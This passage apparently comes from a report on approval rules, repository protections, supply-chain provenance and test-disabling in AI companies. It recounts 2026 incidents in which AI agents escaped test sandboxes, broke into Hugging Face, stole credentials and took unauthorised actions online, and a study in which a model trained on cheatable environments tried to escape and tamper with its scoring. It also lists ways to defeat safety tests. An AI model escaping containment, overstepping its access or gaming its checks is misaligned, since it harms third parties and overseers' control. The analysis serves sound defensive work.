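In a letter to Anthropic's chief executive on 2 September, Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, noted that the earliest of the three incidents had gone undetected for roughly three months (Casar, 2026). He asked whether anyone had collected network logs from the test machines and who, if anyone, had the job of reading them. He complained that an earlier reply from Anthropic had not answered this.

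He also asked whether Anthropic could say that the three incidents were the only ones. The first review had missed a fourth, which was older than the others. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reported that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had gained access to outside systems in January, and that Anthropic did not discover this until August. The company's *alignment assessment cybersecurity incidents* said that the same partner had built all four tests and that Anthropic's wider scan had found no other cases as severe.

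Anthropic said it would monitor test transcripts continuously, improve its tools for investigating them and check its vendors more rigorously. It also said it would approach the fixes as if it alone were responsible. That is the right way to deal with a failure involving two companies, since it gives neither an excuse to wait for the other. The changes address accidental internet connections, but staff can also connect a test on purpose. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a separate test that the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately connected to the internet, in which Claude Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions online.

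An outside investigation of the incidents has begun under an agreement between Anthropic and METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR has access to transcripts from beyond the period in which the incidents occurred, and can establish from them what the models did. To confirm the repair, someone would also have to test the new controls, for example by connecting a test machine to the internet without warning and timing how long the staff took to notice. Casar similarly complained that, without the logs, nobody outside Anthropic could evaluate its assurance that its ordinary safeguards would have prevented the incidents.

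### OpenAI's early warnings

OpenAI's failure was different because several of its staff saw the trouble coming. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks escaped their sealed environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. A technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August describes what its staff had noticed beforehand.

| Date in 2026 | What staff saw | What they did |
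|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent posting on an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Did not escalate it to the people who handle incidents |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged scanning inside the research network, and responders traced it to a hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | A server that supplied software packages had crashed, and responders found that intruders had administrator control of it | Took it offline and removed a login that many tests shared |
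| 7 July | The rebuilt server was running | Resumed the hacking tests |
| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced a break-in | Asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether OpenAI's data was affected |
| 19–20 July | A new alert, then stolen Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | Stopped the tests and told Hugging Face |

The agents reached the internet again on 8 July, a day after the tests resumed, and the main break-in ran from 11 to 13 July. The Axios article *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* concluded that the company had missed some warnings and failed to act on others. OpenAI conceded that, in hindsight, some of the signals could have triggered an earlier response.

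Part of the trouble was that the people with the authority to stop the tests did not know something their own staff had found more than a week before. The staff who responded on 27 June had connected the message board to a hacking test. But according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know on 5 and 6 July that the board existed or understand its significance. This fits Vaughan's concept of structural secrecy well.

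The response of whoever was on call in June is understandable. The environment existed to run hacking tests, so an alert about hacking probably looked normal. Staff who see such alerts regularly will learn to close them, and Anthropic has also dismissed warnings about training environments before.

But the on-call staff also had a default that favoured carrying on. When Ruth proposes a change at Pellworth, nothing happens until Owen approves it. A test that is already running, however, continues until somebody decides to stop it, and that person has to justify what is lost by stopping. So OpenAI could have had many people watching and nobody obliged to act. OpenAI also did not say who approved the restart, and it listed pausing work and approving its restoration among the decisions for which it still needed to clarify who had authority.

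OpenAI's most promising change is to make pausing the default response to a severe alert. Its monitors now look for signs of misbehaviour in the models' written reasoning and actions, and the most severe alerts page staff at any hour. The teams on call are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. For now, the pause depends on people following a written rule, although OpenAI says it is building software to end a test automatically when nobody answers the page. It is also writing a protocol that fixes which behaviours staff must escalate, and it has tightened its network controls.

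OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach, had it been running then. But OpenAI had already studied the incident in detail, and a monitor usually performs better on the case that prompted it than on the next one. CrowdStrike, a security firm, helped validate key findings of the investigation, and METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, assessed how the models had behaved. None of this tested whether OpenAI's staff now pause work when they should. OpenAI said its report focused on technical lessons and that it was still separately reviewing how it responds to such incidents. The human failures are therefore the least documented part of what happened. More about them may emerge, since Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI and other states have asked it to preserve documents.

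### How far the cases can be trusted

In most of these cases, one person, one credential or one unverified assumption was enough to put other people at risk, and the company promised a fix before anyone outside could test it. Outsiders also detected many of the problems. Users of X found xAI's February edit, Hugging Face announced that its systems had been broken into before OpenAI had linked the break-in to its own agents, and Anthropic searched its records because OpenAI had made its incident public.

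These cases aren't enough evidence to conclude that a second approval would have prevented most of the failures. They became public because the damage was visible or because a company chose to disclose it. Grok answers in front of a large audience, so a bad prompt there becomes news, but if somebody loosens a classifier at a less prominent company, the public may never hear about it. Nobody has published how many prompt changes AI companies make without review, or how many of those cause no harm. There is also no comparable list of harmful changes that a second person approved, though it would include Anthropic's Claude Code fault, which passed several reviews.

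The companies also wrote most of the explanations, and they had reasons to prefer some over others. A company that blames one employee, or a misunderstanding with a partner, doesn't have to explain why its systems allowed the mistake. Some explanations are disputed. Amazon, for example, contested press reports that its coding agent had caused an outage. A count of incidents also doesn't show which company is most careless. Anthropic found its fourth incident by searching 481 million transcripts, and a company that had never searched would have reported none.

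## How do code repositories and release systems enforce the limits?

Suppose Pellworth keeps its code on GitHub. Each project has a main branch, the version from which the company builds its releases. An engineer with write permission can push (upload) changes to the project and approve colleagues' proposals. An engineer with admin permission can also change the project's settings. Ruth has write permission, so she can push 0.60 straight to the main branch unless a rule prevents it.

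An administrator can set such rules by protecting the branch. According to GitHub's *About protected branches*, a new rule by default only stops people from deleting the branch and blocks force pushes, which overwrite the branch's history. The administrator has to switch on any other protections. With only the defaults, Ruth can still make her edit, but she can no longer erase the record of it.

### Required reviews and named owners

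If Pellworth requires one approving review, Ruth can't push directly to the main branch. A colleague with write permission must first approve her change. But if 200 engineers have write permission, she can ask any of them, and she will probably ask one who shares her sympathy for chemistry teachers. If Owen requests changes and then goes on holiday, GitHub lets anyone with write permission, including Ruth, dismiss his review. Pellworth can prevent this by restricting who may dismiss reviews.

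A text file called CODEOWNERS can narrow Ruth's choice of reviewer by matching parts of the project to the people or teams who own them. Pellworth's file assigns the classifier's folder to the safety team. By itself, the file only triggers a review request to that team. Once an administrator also switches on the setting that requires an owner's approval, Ruth needs someone on the safety team to approve her changes to that folder.

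The list is easy to get wrong. According to GitHub's *About code owners*, when several lines match a file, only the last one counts. Suppose an engineer wants to speed up changes to page layouts and adds a line at the bottom giving all configuration files to the product team. Ruth's own team then owns the threshold, because it is in a configuration file, even though the new line doesn't mention the classifier. GitHub also skips lines with invalid syntax, and assigns no owner if the named team doesn't exist. If a line names two teams, approval from either is enough.

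Pellworth can require approval from both teams by using a ruleset, GitHub's alternative to branch protection rules. GitHub's *Available rules for rulesets* explains that an administrator can require up to ten approvals from each of up to 15 teams for changes to particular files. Anyone who can read the project can read its rulesets, so Owen can check that the safety team is still on the list without asking an administrator.

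### Required tests and late edits

Ruth's proposal fails the safety test on dangerous requests. If that test is a required check, she can't merge the proposal even with the safety team's approval. But GitHub also allows the merge if the check is skipped. Anyone with write permission can also report a result for any check, so Ruth could mark the test as passed without running it. Pellworth can prevent false reports by naming the one program whose results count. GitHub then blocks the merge if anybody else has set the result.

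A stricter form of the setting requires a proposal to include the latest main branch before it merges. This helps when harmless changes become harmful in combination. Ruth's lower threshold for schools and the sign-up team's unverified "school" box could each pass its tests alone, and only a test of the two together would fail.

Ruth can also make her edit late. She proposes 0.89, Owen approves, and she changes it to 0.60 before merging. GitHub offers two settings against this:

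- Cancelling old approvals. GitHub records what the reviewer approved, and if the proposed changes differ afterwards, the approval lapses. OpenSSF's *Default Branch Should Require New Code Changes After Approval To Be Re-Approved* recommends this setting because an attacker could otherwise slip in dangerous code just before the merge.
- Approval of the last push. Somebody other than the person who last changed the proposal must approve it. Older approvals still stand, which saves time on large proposals with many reviewers.

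GitHub calls cancelling old approvals the safer choice for a company that worries about hijacked proposals. But that alone would not stop a thief who has Owen's account and finds Ruth's harmless proposal waiting for review. The thief could change the threshold in it and then approve it as Owen. The approval would count because it is newer than the edit and Owen is not the proposal's author. The second setting blocks this because Owen's account made the last push. Pellworth should switch on both settings, but neither helps if Ruth controls two accounts. Pellworth therefore also has to check who holds each account.

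### Who can change the rules?

GitHub exempts administrators from branch protection by default. Pellworth can switch the exemption off, but any administrator can switch it on again and bypass the rules alone. Pellworth can give fewer people admin permission, give administrators a separate account for changing settings, and alert the safety team whenever a setting changes. None of these measures stops a determined administrator, but an alert makes it hard to act unnoticed.

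The owners list needs an owner too. GitHub reads the list from the main branch and ignores edits to it in the proposal under review, so Ruth can't remove the safety team and lower the threshold in one proposal. But she can first propose deleting the classifier's line from the list, describe this as tidying up, and get any colleague to approve it. Once that merges, she can lower the threshold in a second proposal without the safety team's approval. If the safety team owns the owners list, the first proposal goes to them for approval.

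Pellworth should protect the tests in the same way, by giving the safety team ownership of the pass mark, the 1,000 requests, and the files that tell the CI system which tests to run. Otherwise an engineer could add a condition that skips the safety test, and GitHub would count the skipped test as a pass.

The owners list protects only the files it names. Ruth could leave the threshold at 0.90 and edit a different file so that the program adds 0.30 to every score before comparing it. Owners of the classifier's folder would not see that proposal. xAI's July 2025 update went wrong in a similar way, when a code change altered the prompt. A required test measures what the whole classifier does, so it can catch the edit whichever file Ruth changes. Pellworth still needs the owners list as well, because an engineer who can edit the test can defeat it.

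### From the reviewed code to the released package

The LiteLLM attackers published directly to the public registry, so no branch rule could have stopped them. Catching such a release requires checking that the package was built from the reviewed code.

SLSA, pronounced "salsa" and short for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, is a specification for doing this. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), part of the nonprofit Linux Foundation, runs it. Its main tool is provenance, a record of how a version of the code or a package came to exist. The specification originally put everything in a single set of levels, dropped the source requirements in version 1.0, and brought them back when SLSA (2025) released version 1.2 in November of that year. That version was still SLSA's current one in June 2026. The two tracks are separate, so a project can reach a high level on one and a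 low level on the other. SLSA's *Source* and SLSA's *Build* set these requirements:

| Level | Requirement | Effect at Pellworth |
|---|---|---|
| Source 1 | Keep the code in a version control system | Staff can identify the exact version that contains 0.60 |
| Source 2 | Preserve the full history, and record who made each change, when, and under which controls | Ruth can't erase her edit |
| Source 3 | Enforce the organisation's own stated controls continuously | A required safety test can't lapse without leaving a gap in the record |
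| Source 4 | Two trusted people agree to every change to a protected branch, including late edits | Ruth can't merge 0.60 alone |
| Build 0 | None | Nobody can tell which code went into the package |
| Build 1 | Follow a consistent build process and publish provenance | Staff notice a package built by accident from the wrong version, but anyone can forge the record |
| Build 2 | A hosted build platform creates and signs the provenance, and users check the signature | Staff can detect a package that somebody altered after the build |
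| Build 3 | Also keep builds from affecting one another, and keep the signing key away from the project's own build steps | An engineer who writes Pellworth's build steps can't forge the record |

SLSA's Source Level 3 partly addresses the case where an administrator switches off a rule, merges a change, and switches the rule back on. Any change that enters while a control is off breaks that control's continuity, and the record of continuous enforcement has to restart from a new version. The administrator can still do this, but the history shows a gap. Users can't easily see how long the record has been unbroken, though SLSA lists adding that figure to the summaries they receive as a possible future change.

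At Level 4, an organisation may permanently exempt a "trusted robot", such as a program that updates outside libraries, from the two-person rule. The specification requires that no one be able to change the robot's identity or code alone, since that person could then use the exemption to bypass the rule.

A signed record lets Pellworth check each package directly, so it doesn't have to rely on configuring its systems to release packages only through the official build. SLSA describes such configurations as "almost impossible to get right and keep right", because staff grant too much access or make mistakes. But Pellworth then has to trust the build platform, and an administrator of that platform may still be able to tamper with it. The specification accepts that companies have to trust some platforms, and advises them to use few and harden those.

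Provenance also shows only where code came from, not whether the code is good. And a package's level covers only the package itself, not the outside libraries it installs. *Evaluating Software Supply Chain Security in Research Software* (Hegewald and Beyer, 2025) recounts an attack on users of PyTorch, a library that AI researchers use widely. People who installed a preview version between 25 and 30 December 2022 also received a malicious program that collected sensitive information from their machines. The attackers had replaced one of the packages PyTorch depends on, without touching PyTorch's own source code. A clean record for PyTorch would not have revealed the attack, so a company has to check each dependency as well.

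### Google's check at launch

Signed records help only if something blocks packages that lack them. Google built a check that does this when a program starts on Borg, the system that runs programs across its data centres. Google later put the check's main ideas into SLSA. Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg*, last updated in May 2024, describes the check's steps.

An engineer writes a change, and at least one other engineer, including an owner of the system, must approve it. A locked-down build system turns the code into a program and signs a record of what went into it. When someone asks Borg to run the program, Borg compares the record with a policy for that service. By default, the policy requires that the code came from the official repository and that the launch settings went through the same review. Borg gives the program the cryptographic credentials it needs to prove its identity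 to other services only if the program passes this check. A program without these credentials can't reach users' data. The check applies even when the person launching the program has permission to do so.

At Pellworth, a similar check would stop the release engineer who tries to launch an unreviewed package, the build administrator who slips in a threshold of 0.60 without a matching record, and anyone who passes 0.60 as a launch setting. It wouldn't cover Ruth's control panel if the classifier reads its threshold from there after starting. In that case, Pellworth would have to move the threshold into the reviewed configuration and make the panel read-only.

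Google treats the policies as code, so loosening one also requires review. It rechecks running programs at least once a day and notifies the owners of any that no longer comply. Engineers can override the launch check in an emergency, but they must give a reason, and Google alerts its central security team.

The exceptions matter most for AI. Google says human review before launch doesn't suit some work, "notably iterative development of machine learning code", and that it uses alternative controls there, which it doesn't describe. Development and testing jobs that can't reach sensitive data also run with fewer controls. But training code matters for safety even when it never touches customer data, and the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents of 2026 began in test environments. A developer that copied Google's system as described would leave much of its riskiest work under controls that outsiders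 know nothing about. Google also gives no count of exceptions or emergency overrides, so readers can't tell how often engineers bypass the check.

### Access for one task

Engineers sometimes need to do work that doesn't go through a proposal, such as reading live records to find a fault or restarting a frozen program. The Frontier Model Forum recommends that AI companies avoid "static or persistent credentials", such as the login Ruth kept from her old project.

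With task-limited access, Ruth starts each day with no access to the live system. To find out why the classifier refused a teacher's question, she files a request that names the task. Owen approves it, and the system issues her a login that reads the classifier's records for four hours and then stops working. Nobody has to remember to cancel it. A thief who steals her password at midnight can only file a request. But during the four hours, the login can still be misused within its scope. And if each request takes an hour to process, engineers will ask for the widest access for the longest period, and Pellworth will slowly return to standing access.

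Pellworth can narrow the engineer's powers further by never letting her log in to the server, where she could type any command. Instead, she gets an administrative tool that allows only a few actions the safety team has approved in advance: restart the classifier, raise the threshold, or return to an earlier release. The tool logs each use. It suits Pellworth's rule that any engineer may tighten the safeguards alone but needs a second person to loosen them.

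Someone has to check every item on the menu for risks. Returning to an earlier release is dangerous if that release had a threshold of 0.80, as is restarting the classifier if the assistant keeps answering while the classifier is down. The safety team must also own the tool's code, or Ruth could add "lower the threshold" to the menu.

### Approval by several keyholders

Pellworth might want approval from a small named group for its most sensitive actions, such as copying the weights or removing the safety team from the owners list. In a k-of-n scheme, n people hold keys and an action needs approval from any k of them. A joint bank account that needs signatures from two of its five trustees is a 2-of-5 scheme.

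Suppose k is 2. Assume that each keyholder has a 60% chance of answering within an hour at night and, as in the earlier calculation, a 0.5% chance each year of having their account stolen. If these chances are independent, the results for different values of n are:

| Keyholders (n) | Chance of finding two within an hour | Chance that thieves get two accounts in the same year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 36% | 1 in 40,000 |
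| 5 | 91% | about 1 in 4,000 |
| 10 | 99.8% | about 1 in 900 |
| 50 | almost 100% | about 1 in 40 |

With two keyholders, Pellworth gets no answer on most nights, and if one of them resigns without handing over the key, nobody can act. Staff who run into this a few times will build a bypass. With fifty keyholders, the scheme protects much less against theft, and anyone who wants an approval can keep asking until one of the other 49 says yes. A group of five to ten looks about right in this example.

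Raising k reduces availability. With a 3-of-5 scheme, the chance that enough keys are stolen falls to about 1 in 800,000, but Pellworth would find three keyholders within the hour on only 68% of nights. That is fine for copying weights, which can wait until morning. Who holds the keys matters as much as the numbers. If all five keyholders report to the head of product, or would fall for the same phishing email, the figures in the table greatly understate the risk.

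An ordinary required review is also a 2-of-n scheme, in which the author is one of the two and n is the number of people with write permission. If all 200 engineers at a company have write permission, n is 200. Owner approval limits the possible approvers to one team, which is probably its main benefit.

### Projects with one or two maintainers

All this requires a second person, but many AI systems depend on open-source software that only one or two people maintain, often unpaid. GitHub's rule requiring review by particular teams isn't available for projects that belong to a personal account, since those accounts have no teams.

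No published figure seems to cover open-source AI projects as a group. The nearest evidence comes from OpenSSF Scorecard, a tool that scores a project's security practices from 0 to 10. Hegewald and Beyer ran it in April 2025 on 3,248 research software projects, most of which had passed peer review. On branch protection, 69.6% scored 0 and 0.1% scored 10. Only 15.1% required a reviewer's approval before a merge, and 62.9% scored 0 on code review. Scorecard also checks whether a project limits the permissions of its automated workflows, and 96.9% of the projects with a result did not restrict them to the minimum. The LiteLLM attack began with credentials stolen from an automated workflow.

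Those figures don't show that the maintainers are careless. Scorecard deducts seven points for one change that no other human reviewed and three more if there are several, so anyone who works alone soon scores 0, however careful they are. Many of the projects were also dormant: 63.5% scored 0 on the tool's check for recent activity, and a project that nobody changes hardly needs a reviewer. Inactivity is also common among Python packages generally. *Forecasting the Maintained Score from the OpenSSF Scorecard* (2026) cites an earlier analysis of the PyPI registry in which 75.9% of packages scored 0 on that check. Hegewald and Beyer suggest that maintainers lack awareness, knowledge or resources, but say this is speculation.

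In an April post on its draft source track, SLSA (2025) called two-party review controversial in its community because large companies adopt it early and small projects find it very hard. The draft requires it only at the top level, so someone working alone can still reach Source Level 3. The post also suggested that reviewers focus on security rather than variable names.

Maintainers' time is also getting scarcer. *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (2026) found that proposals to 294 widely used projects rose after 2025 while the share merged fell, most sharply for one-time contributors. It attributes this to a surge in plausible but poor AI-generated code. Some projects have responded by restricting who may contribute, which saves time now but excludes newcomers, one of whom might have become the missing second maintainer.

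One substitute available to a lone maintainer is delay. The maintainer can publish a release as a preview and make it final a week later, which gives users and automated scanners time to examine it. Users can also wait before installing anything new. A week's wait would have avoided the malicious PyTorch dependency, which was available for about five days. But delay works only if somebody examines the release in the meantime, and it holds up urgent security fixes. If the maintainer exempts those fixes, an attacker can avoid the delay by labeling a malicious release as a fix.

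Outside reviewers are another option. Two lone maintainers can read each other's releases, or a company that depends on a library can lend an engineer for a few hours a month. Under SLSA's definitions, an outsider may review a change but can't approve it unless the project makes them a trusted person. Reviews by outsiders without that status therefore don't qualify a project for Source Level 4, though they may still catch problems.

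Public records are the easiest limit to adopt. A maintainer working alone can build on a hosted platform that signs a record of each release, and anyone can then compare the release with the public code. A registry could also use these records to reject any package that didn't come from the official repository, which is one of the uses SLSA suggests. That would stop an attacker who had only a stolen upload password. An attacker who took over the maintainer's GitHub account could still add malicious code to the repository and release it with a valid record, but the code would be public, so other people might notice it.

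Companies that use the software should do much of this work. If Pellworth's classifier relies on a library with one maintainer, Pellworth can keep its own copy and have two engineers read each update before adopting it. Google recommends keeping copies of outside code and checking them regularly, though it acknowledges that it often lacks the same review controls for every change outside developers make.

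## Why forbid disabling tests, and what if a test is wrong?

Pellworth can make its safety test a required check and give the safety team ownership of the files behind it. The safety team must still decide when those files may change, because tests go out of date and some fail for no good reason. The simplest policy, that nobody may delete a safety test, would not stop Ruth from releasing her threshold of 0.60.

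### Disabling a test without deleting it

At 0.60 the classifier blocks 930 of the test's 1,000 dangerous requests, 60 short of the pass mark. Ruth, or somebody helping her, could get past the test in any of these ways:

- Skipping. She marks the test to be skipped until somebody has time to look at it.
- Loosening the pass mark. She changes 990 to 900.
- Narrowing the test set. If the pass mark is 99%, she can remove 61 of the 70 requests that get through, calling them out of date. The classifier then blocks 930 of 939, which is 99.04%.
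- Forcing the merge. The test runs and fails, and a maintainer merges the change anyway.
- Dismissing the warning. A reviewer records the failure as a false alarm.
- Repeating the test until it passes. This works if the result varies from run to run.

All of these have the same effect as deleting the test, and some are harder to notice. A colleague may spot a missing test, but a loosened one still passes, so people who see the result are likely to think the code is fine. A ban therefore has to cover any action that lets through a change the test would have blocked.

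The attack on xz, a compression tool included in most Linux systems, shows how much damage someone can do without deleting a test. An unknown person using the name Jia Tan spent years gaining the trust of its maintainer, Lasse Collin, became a co-maintainer, and hid a backdoor in the versions released in early 2024. Tan had already weakened the project's checks, which included Google's OSS-Fuzz, a service that tests open-source programs by feeding them huge numbers of odd inputs. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* records that in March 2023 Tan changed the settings so that OSS-Fuzz sent its bug reports to Tan. In June another apparently invented contributor supplied code that the backdoor later relied on. The code used IFUNC, a feature that lets a program choose between versions of a function as it starts. On 7 July Tan had IFUNC support switched off in the builds that OSS-Fuzz tested.

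The fuzzing continued, but it no longer covered the feature that the attacker needed. A developer on the mailing list of Openwall (2024), a security project, suspected that the setting also kept the backdoor out of the fuzzing builds. He noted that IFUNC had real technical problems, which gave Tan a convenient excuse.

Tan also sabotaged the check in xz's build instructions that was supposed to turn on Landlock wherever the system supported it. Landlock is a Linux feature that restricts what a program can reach. According to the description of Collin's repair, which Velvindron (2024) reposted in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, the sabotaged check "never enabled it". Tan then rewrote the project's security policy in an attempt to contain the disclosure of any flaws people found, according to LWN's *Free software's not-so-eXZellent adventure*.

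Tan had no control over tests that other people ran. Tan pressed the Linux distribution Fedora to adopt the new version. After it did, Fedora's developers received reports that a test using Valgrind, a tool for finding memory errors, was failing. Pellworth could get similar protection by having a few safety tests run by a team that the product engineers can't instruct.

### Why honest engineers do it

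Most people who disable a test are trying to finish legitimate work, and the test is often faulty. Engineers call a test flaky if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code. Suppose Pellworth runs 300 tests on every proposal, and each has a 1% chance of failing on a correct change. If these failures are independent, a correct change has about a 5% chance (0.99^300) of passing all 300.

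Suppose also that 2 in every 100 proposals really are faulty and that the tests always catch them.

| Chance that each test fails wrongly | Chance that a correct change passes all 300 | Share of failed proposals that are really faulty |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 2% |
| 0.1% | 74% | 7% |
| 0.01% | 97% | 41% |

At the 1% rate, an engineer who dismisses every failure without looking is right 98 times out of 100. If Pellworth banned disabling tests under those conditions, almost no work would get through, and managers would soon drop the ban or engineers would find a way around it.

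Most projects do better than that. *Evaluating Shaker for Flaky Test Detection in Python Projects* (2026) cites a study of 876,186 tests in Python projects, which found 7,571 flaky ones, fewer than 1 in 100. *Systemic Flakiness* (2025) found that 75% of flaky tests failed in clusters with a shared cause. The average cluster had 13.5 tests, so one repair could fix about a dozen. In the extreme case where all 300 of Pellworth's tests failed in groups of that size, there would be about 22 separate chances of a false failure instead of 300, and a correct change would pass 80% of the time even at the 1% rate.

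Engineers who dismiss failures by habit are often wrong. *Is this Build Failure Related to my Patch* (2026) cites a study of projects on Travis CI, a service that runs tests for developers, in which 18% of test runs failed and only 13% of those failures were flaky. But an engineer has a fair complaint too when a failure is real but unrelated to the change under test, for example because an earlier change broke the main branch. Checking failures also takes time. *Cross-Project Flakiness* (2026) cites a finding that flaky tests used up at least 2.5% of developers' productive time in one industrial setting.

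### Making tests reliable enough to block

Pellworth can limit its strict ban on disabling tests to the safety tests. Most of the 300 tests check things like page layouts, and engineers can switch those off without endangering anybody. If ten are safety tests and each fails wrongly 1% of the time, a correct change passes all ten about 90% of the time. That is tolerable, and the staff have time to investigate each failure.

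The best time to check a test's reliability is before it can block changes. *Evaluating Shaker for Flaky Test Detection in Python Projects* also cites a six-year study of 26 projects in which 85% of flaky tests were flaky when first added or directly modified. Reading a test is a poor way to check whether it is flaky. *How Far Are We from Detecting Flaky Tests* (2026) argues that a test's code often lacks the information needed to tell, and that benchmark shortcuts inflated the reported success of tools that rely on the code.

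So Pellworth has to run a new test many times on code it knows is good. If the test passes *n* times in a row, Pellworth can be about 95% confident that the test's false-failure rate is below 3/*n*. It takes 300 passes in a row to show a rate below 1%, and 30,000 to show a rate below 0.01%. If a test takes a tenth of a second, 30,000 runs take 50 minutes. If it sends 1,000 requests to the classifier, 30,000 runs send 30 million.

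Results of AI tests can also vary because each run uses different test cases. Suppose Pellworth draws 1,000 fresh dangerous requests for each run, so that nobody can tune the classifier to a fixed list. A classifier that really blocks 99.2% of such requests meets the 99% standard, but it will fail the test by chance about 18% of the time. One that blocks only 98.5% will pass about 12% of the time. If Ruth may run the test three times and keep the best result, the second classifier's chance of passing rises to nearly a third.

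Repeating an ordinary flaky test is often reasonable, but repeating a sampled safety test gives a dangerous change more chances to pass. Pellworth should use a larger sample instead. With 10,000 requests, the good classifier fails the test only about 1% of the time, and the bad one almost never passes.

### PyTorch's public switches

PyTorch's full test suite would take more than 24 hours to run on one machine. PyTorch's *Continuous Integration* explains how to disable a test. Somebody with write permission opens an issue (a public discussion page on GitHub) titled "DISABLED" followed by the test's name, and the test stays off until somebody closes the issue. The instructions tell contributors never to do this unless they are sure, and to plan a repair so that the test doesn't stay off indefinitely, but they set no deadline.

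A few failures can be enough to get a test disabled. PyTorch's *DISABLED test_sdpa_backwards_cuda_bfloat16 (__main__.TestNestedTensorSubclassCUDA)* disabled a test that had failed twice and passed twice in three hours. The issue also warns developers, in capital letters, not to assume that all is well when the results are green, because PyTorch now hides flaky tests from them.

In August 2026 PyTorch published newer rules for whole jobs, which are batches of tests. The project keeps a branch of the code on which all essential jobs pass, so that contributors have a stable base to work from. Under *viable/strict CI Jobs* (2026), a job can join the essential set only if it failed on fewer than 10% of the main branch's versions over the past week, and should leave if it fails on more than 15%. Someone with write permission can also open a public issue marking a job as unstable, so that it keeps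 running but no longer blocks anything. Three core jobs can never be marked unstable.

Pellworth could copy much of this. An unstable job still produces results that staff can study, and the core jobs are a minimum set of checks that nobody can drop in a hurry. But PyTorch's percentage counts every failure outside a widespread outage, whether the test or the code was at fault. If Pellworth applied the 15% rule to its safety test and the live classifier had become too loose, the test would fail every day and lose its power to block just when the company needed it.

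PyTorch also allows forced merges. The 2022 edition of PyTorch's *Bot commands* describes the option as "Merge without checking anything" and requires a written reason for later audit. On the project's forum, PyTorch staff recommended updating a proposal and getting a clean set of results instead, but maintainers still force merges. ezyang (2026), in *mergedog*, describes a proposal with seven failures. An AI assistant attributed three to network timeouts and one to a test that ran too long. The other three came from a single test that PyTorch's own tool had already marked as flaky. ezyang agreed with the assistant and forced the merge.

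That judgement looks sound, since none of the failures involved the files the proposal changed. But a single maintainer made it, and outsiders can't tell how common such merges are because PyTorch doesn't seem to publish a current rate. It could calculate one, because every forced merge comes with a stated reason.

### Why workers defeat machine guards

Factories have the same problem with the guards on their machines. A typical guard is a door with a switch that stops the machine when the door opens, and workers bypass it by taping down the switch or plugging in a spare key. Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues (2006), in *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery*, studied the practice for Germany's statutory accident insurers.

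The study is best known for the figure of 37%. KAN's *Machine safety* (2012), from a German body that works on safety standards, reported that workers had permanently or temporarily defeated around 37% of protective devices. The full German report, which DGUV, the insurers' association, has put online, shows that this was an estimate. The researchers asked 940 people, about two-thirds of them inspectors or safety specialists, what share they thought workers had defeated, rather than counting guards in a random sample of factories. The average answer was just under 37%, while safety specialists employed by the companies put it at just under a third.

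The researchers also examined 202 cases in which inspectors had found a defeated guard or an employee had pointed one out. These cases can't show how common the practice is, but they are better evidence about motives. Workers needed about 12 minutes on average to defeat a guard, and in about three-quarters of the cases they needed no special tool. The benefits operators named most often were faster work and a better view of what the machine was doing. Only 3% saw defeating the guard as a sporting challenge. Among the 940 people in the general survey, 43% of the reasons given were about saving time, working under time pressure or producing more.

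On about 30 to 40% of the machines where workers had defeated a guard for set-up or automatic running, the job couldn't be done safely with the guard in place. These are what Reason calls necessary violations, and a stricter ban wouldn't have removed the need for them. Managers at these sites often knew about the practice, and they tolerated it in almost 60% of the cases.

Temporary exceptions tended to become permanent. When workers bypassed a guard for a particular task, they left it bypassed during automatic running in 69% of cases, although they could have restored 90% of the guards quickly. Operators also came to see less danger, rating the hazard at 2.5 on average on a scale from 1 to 6, while inspectors and safety specialists rated it at 4.2.

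DGUV's *Aktuelle Zahlen zum Manipulationsgeschehen* reports a newer survey of 839 people, mostly safety specialists, which ran from 2020 to 2022. They estimated that workers had defeated guards on 27.2% of machines. This doesn't show a fall from 37%, because the earlier question was about devices in metalworking and the later one was about machines in many industries. In companies where a manager had knowingly allowed tampering at least once, the estimate was 33%, against 22.9% elsewhere. The same people reported both, so the link may partly reflect how pessimistic they were, but it fits the earlier finding that managers often knew about tampering.

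Pellworth faces an equivalent situation when a broken test holds up an urgent fix. The company can ban disabling the test, but it should also provide a permitted way to ship the fix.

### Anthropic's dismissed warnings

Reviewers can also effectively disable a check by dismissing its warnings. Late in training, a model practises on automatically scored tasks, which developers call environments. If the scoring has a loophole, the model can learn to exploit it instead of doing the task. Anthropic uses automated monitors to flag suspect environments, and a person then decides whether each flag is right.

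By spring 2026 Anthropic was producing training environments faster than it could vet them. For about a month starting in April, it froze all changes to the environments used in its main training runs. Staff rebuilt the review process while the people who had built the environments tested and fixed them. Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments for loopholes, broken tasks or wrong settings, and required every fixed environment to be certified again before it returned to training.

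The company later found that human reviewers had dismissed some valid flags as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. It didn't say how many valid flags were dismissed or how many of the monitors' flags were false, so it is unclear whether false alarms had worn the reviewers down or they had misjudged some environments. To address both possibilities, Anthropic is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag and expects to work with the environments' owners to make the flags more precise.

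To see what such flaws can do, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real environments that it knew models could cheat. In simulated tests, the model tried to break out of its isolated computer and was willing to tamper with its own scoring. The same model did not misbehave to the same degree before that training. The experiment concentrated flawed environments in the training, and Anthropic ran and reported it itself, so it doesn't show how much harm a few dismissed flags did. It is still a good reason to treat dismissing a warning as seriously as removing a test.

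### A rule that allows for wrong tests

Suppose Ruth notices that 40 of the 1,000 requests in Pellworth's safety test are questions whose answers are in any school chemistry book. The test is wrong, and Pellworth needs a procedure that lets her correct it without also letting her release 0.60.

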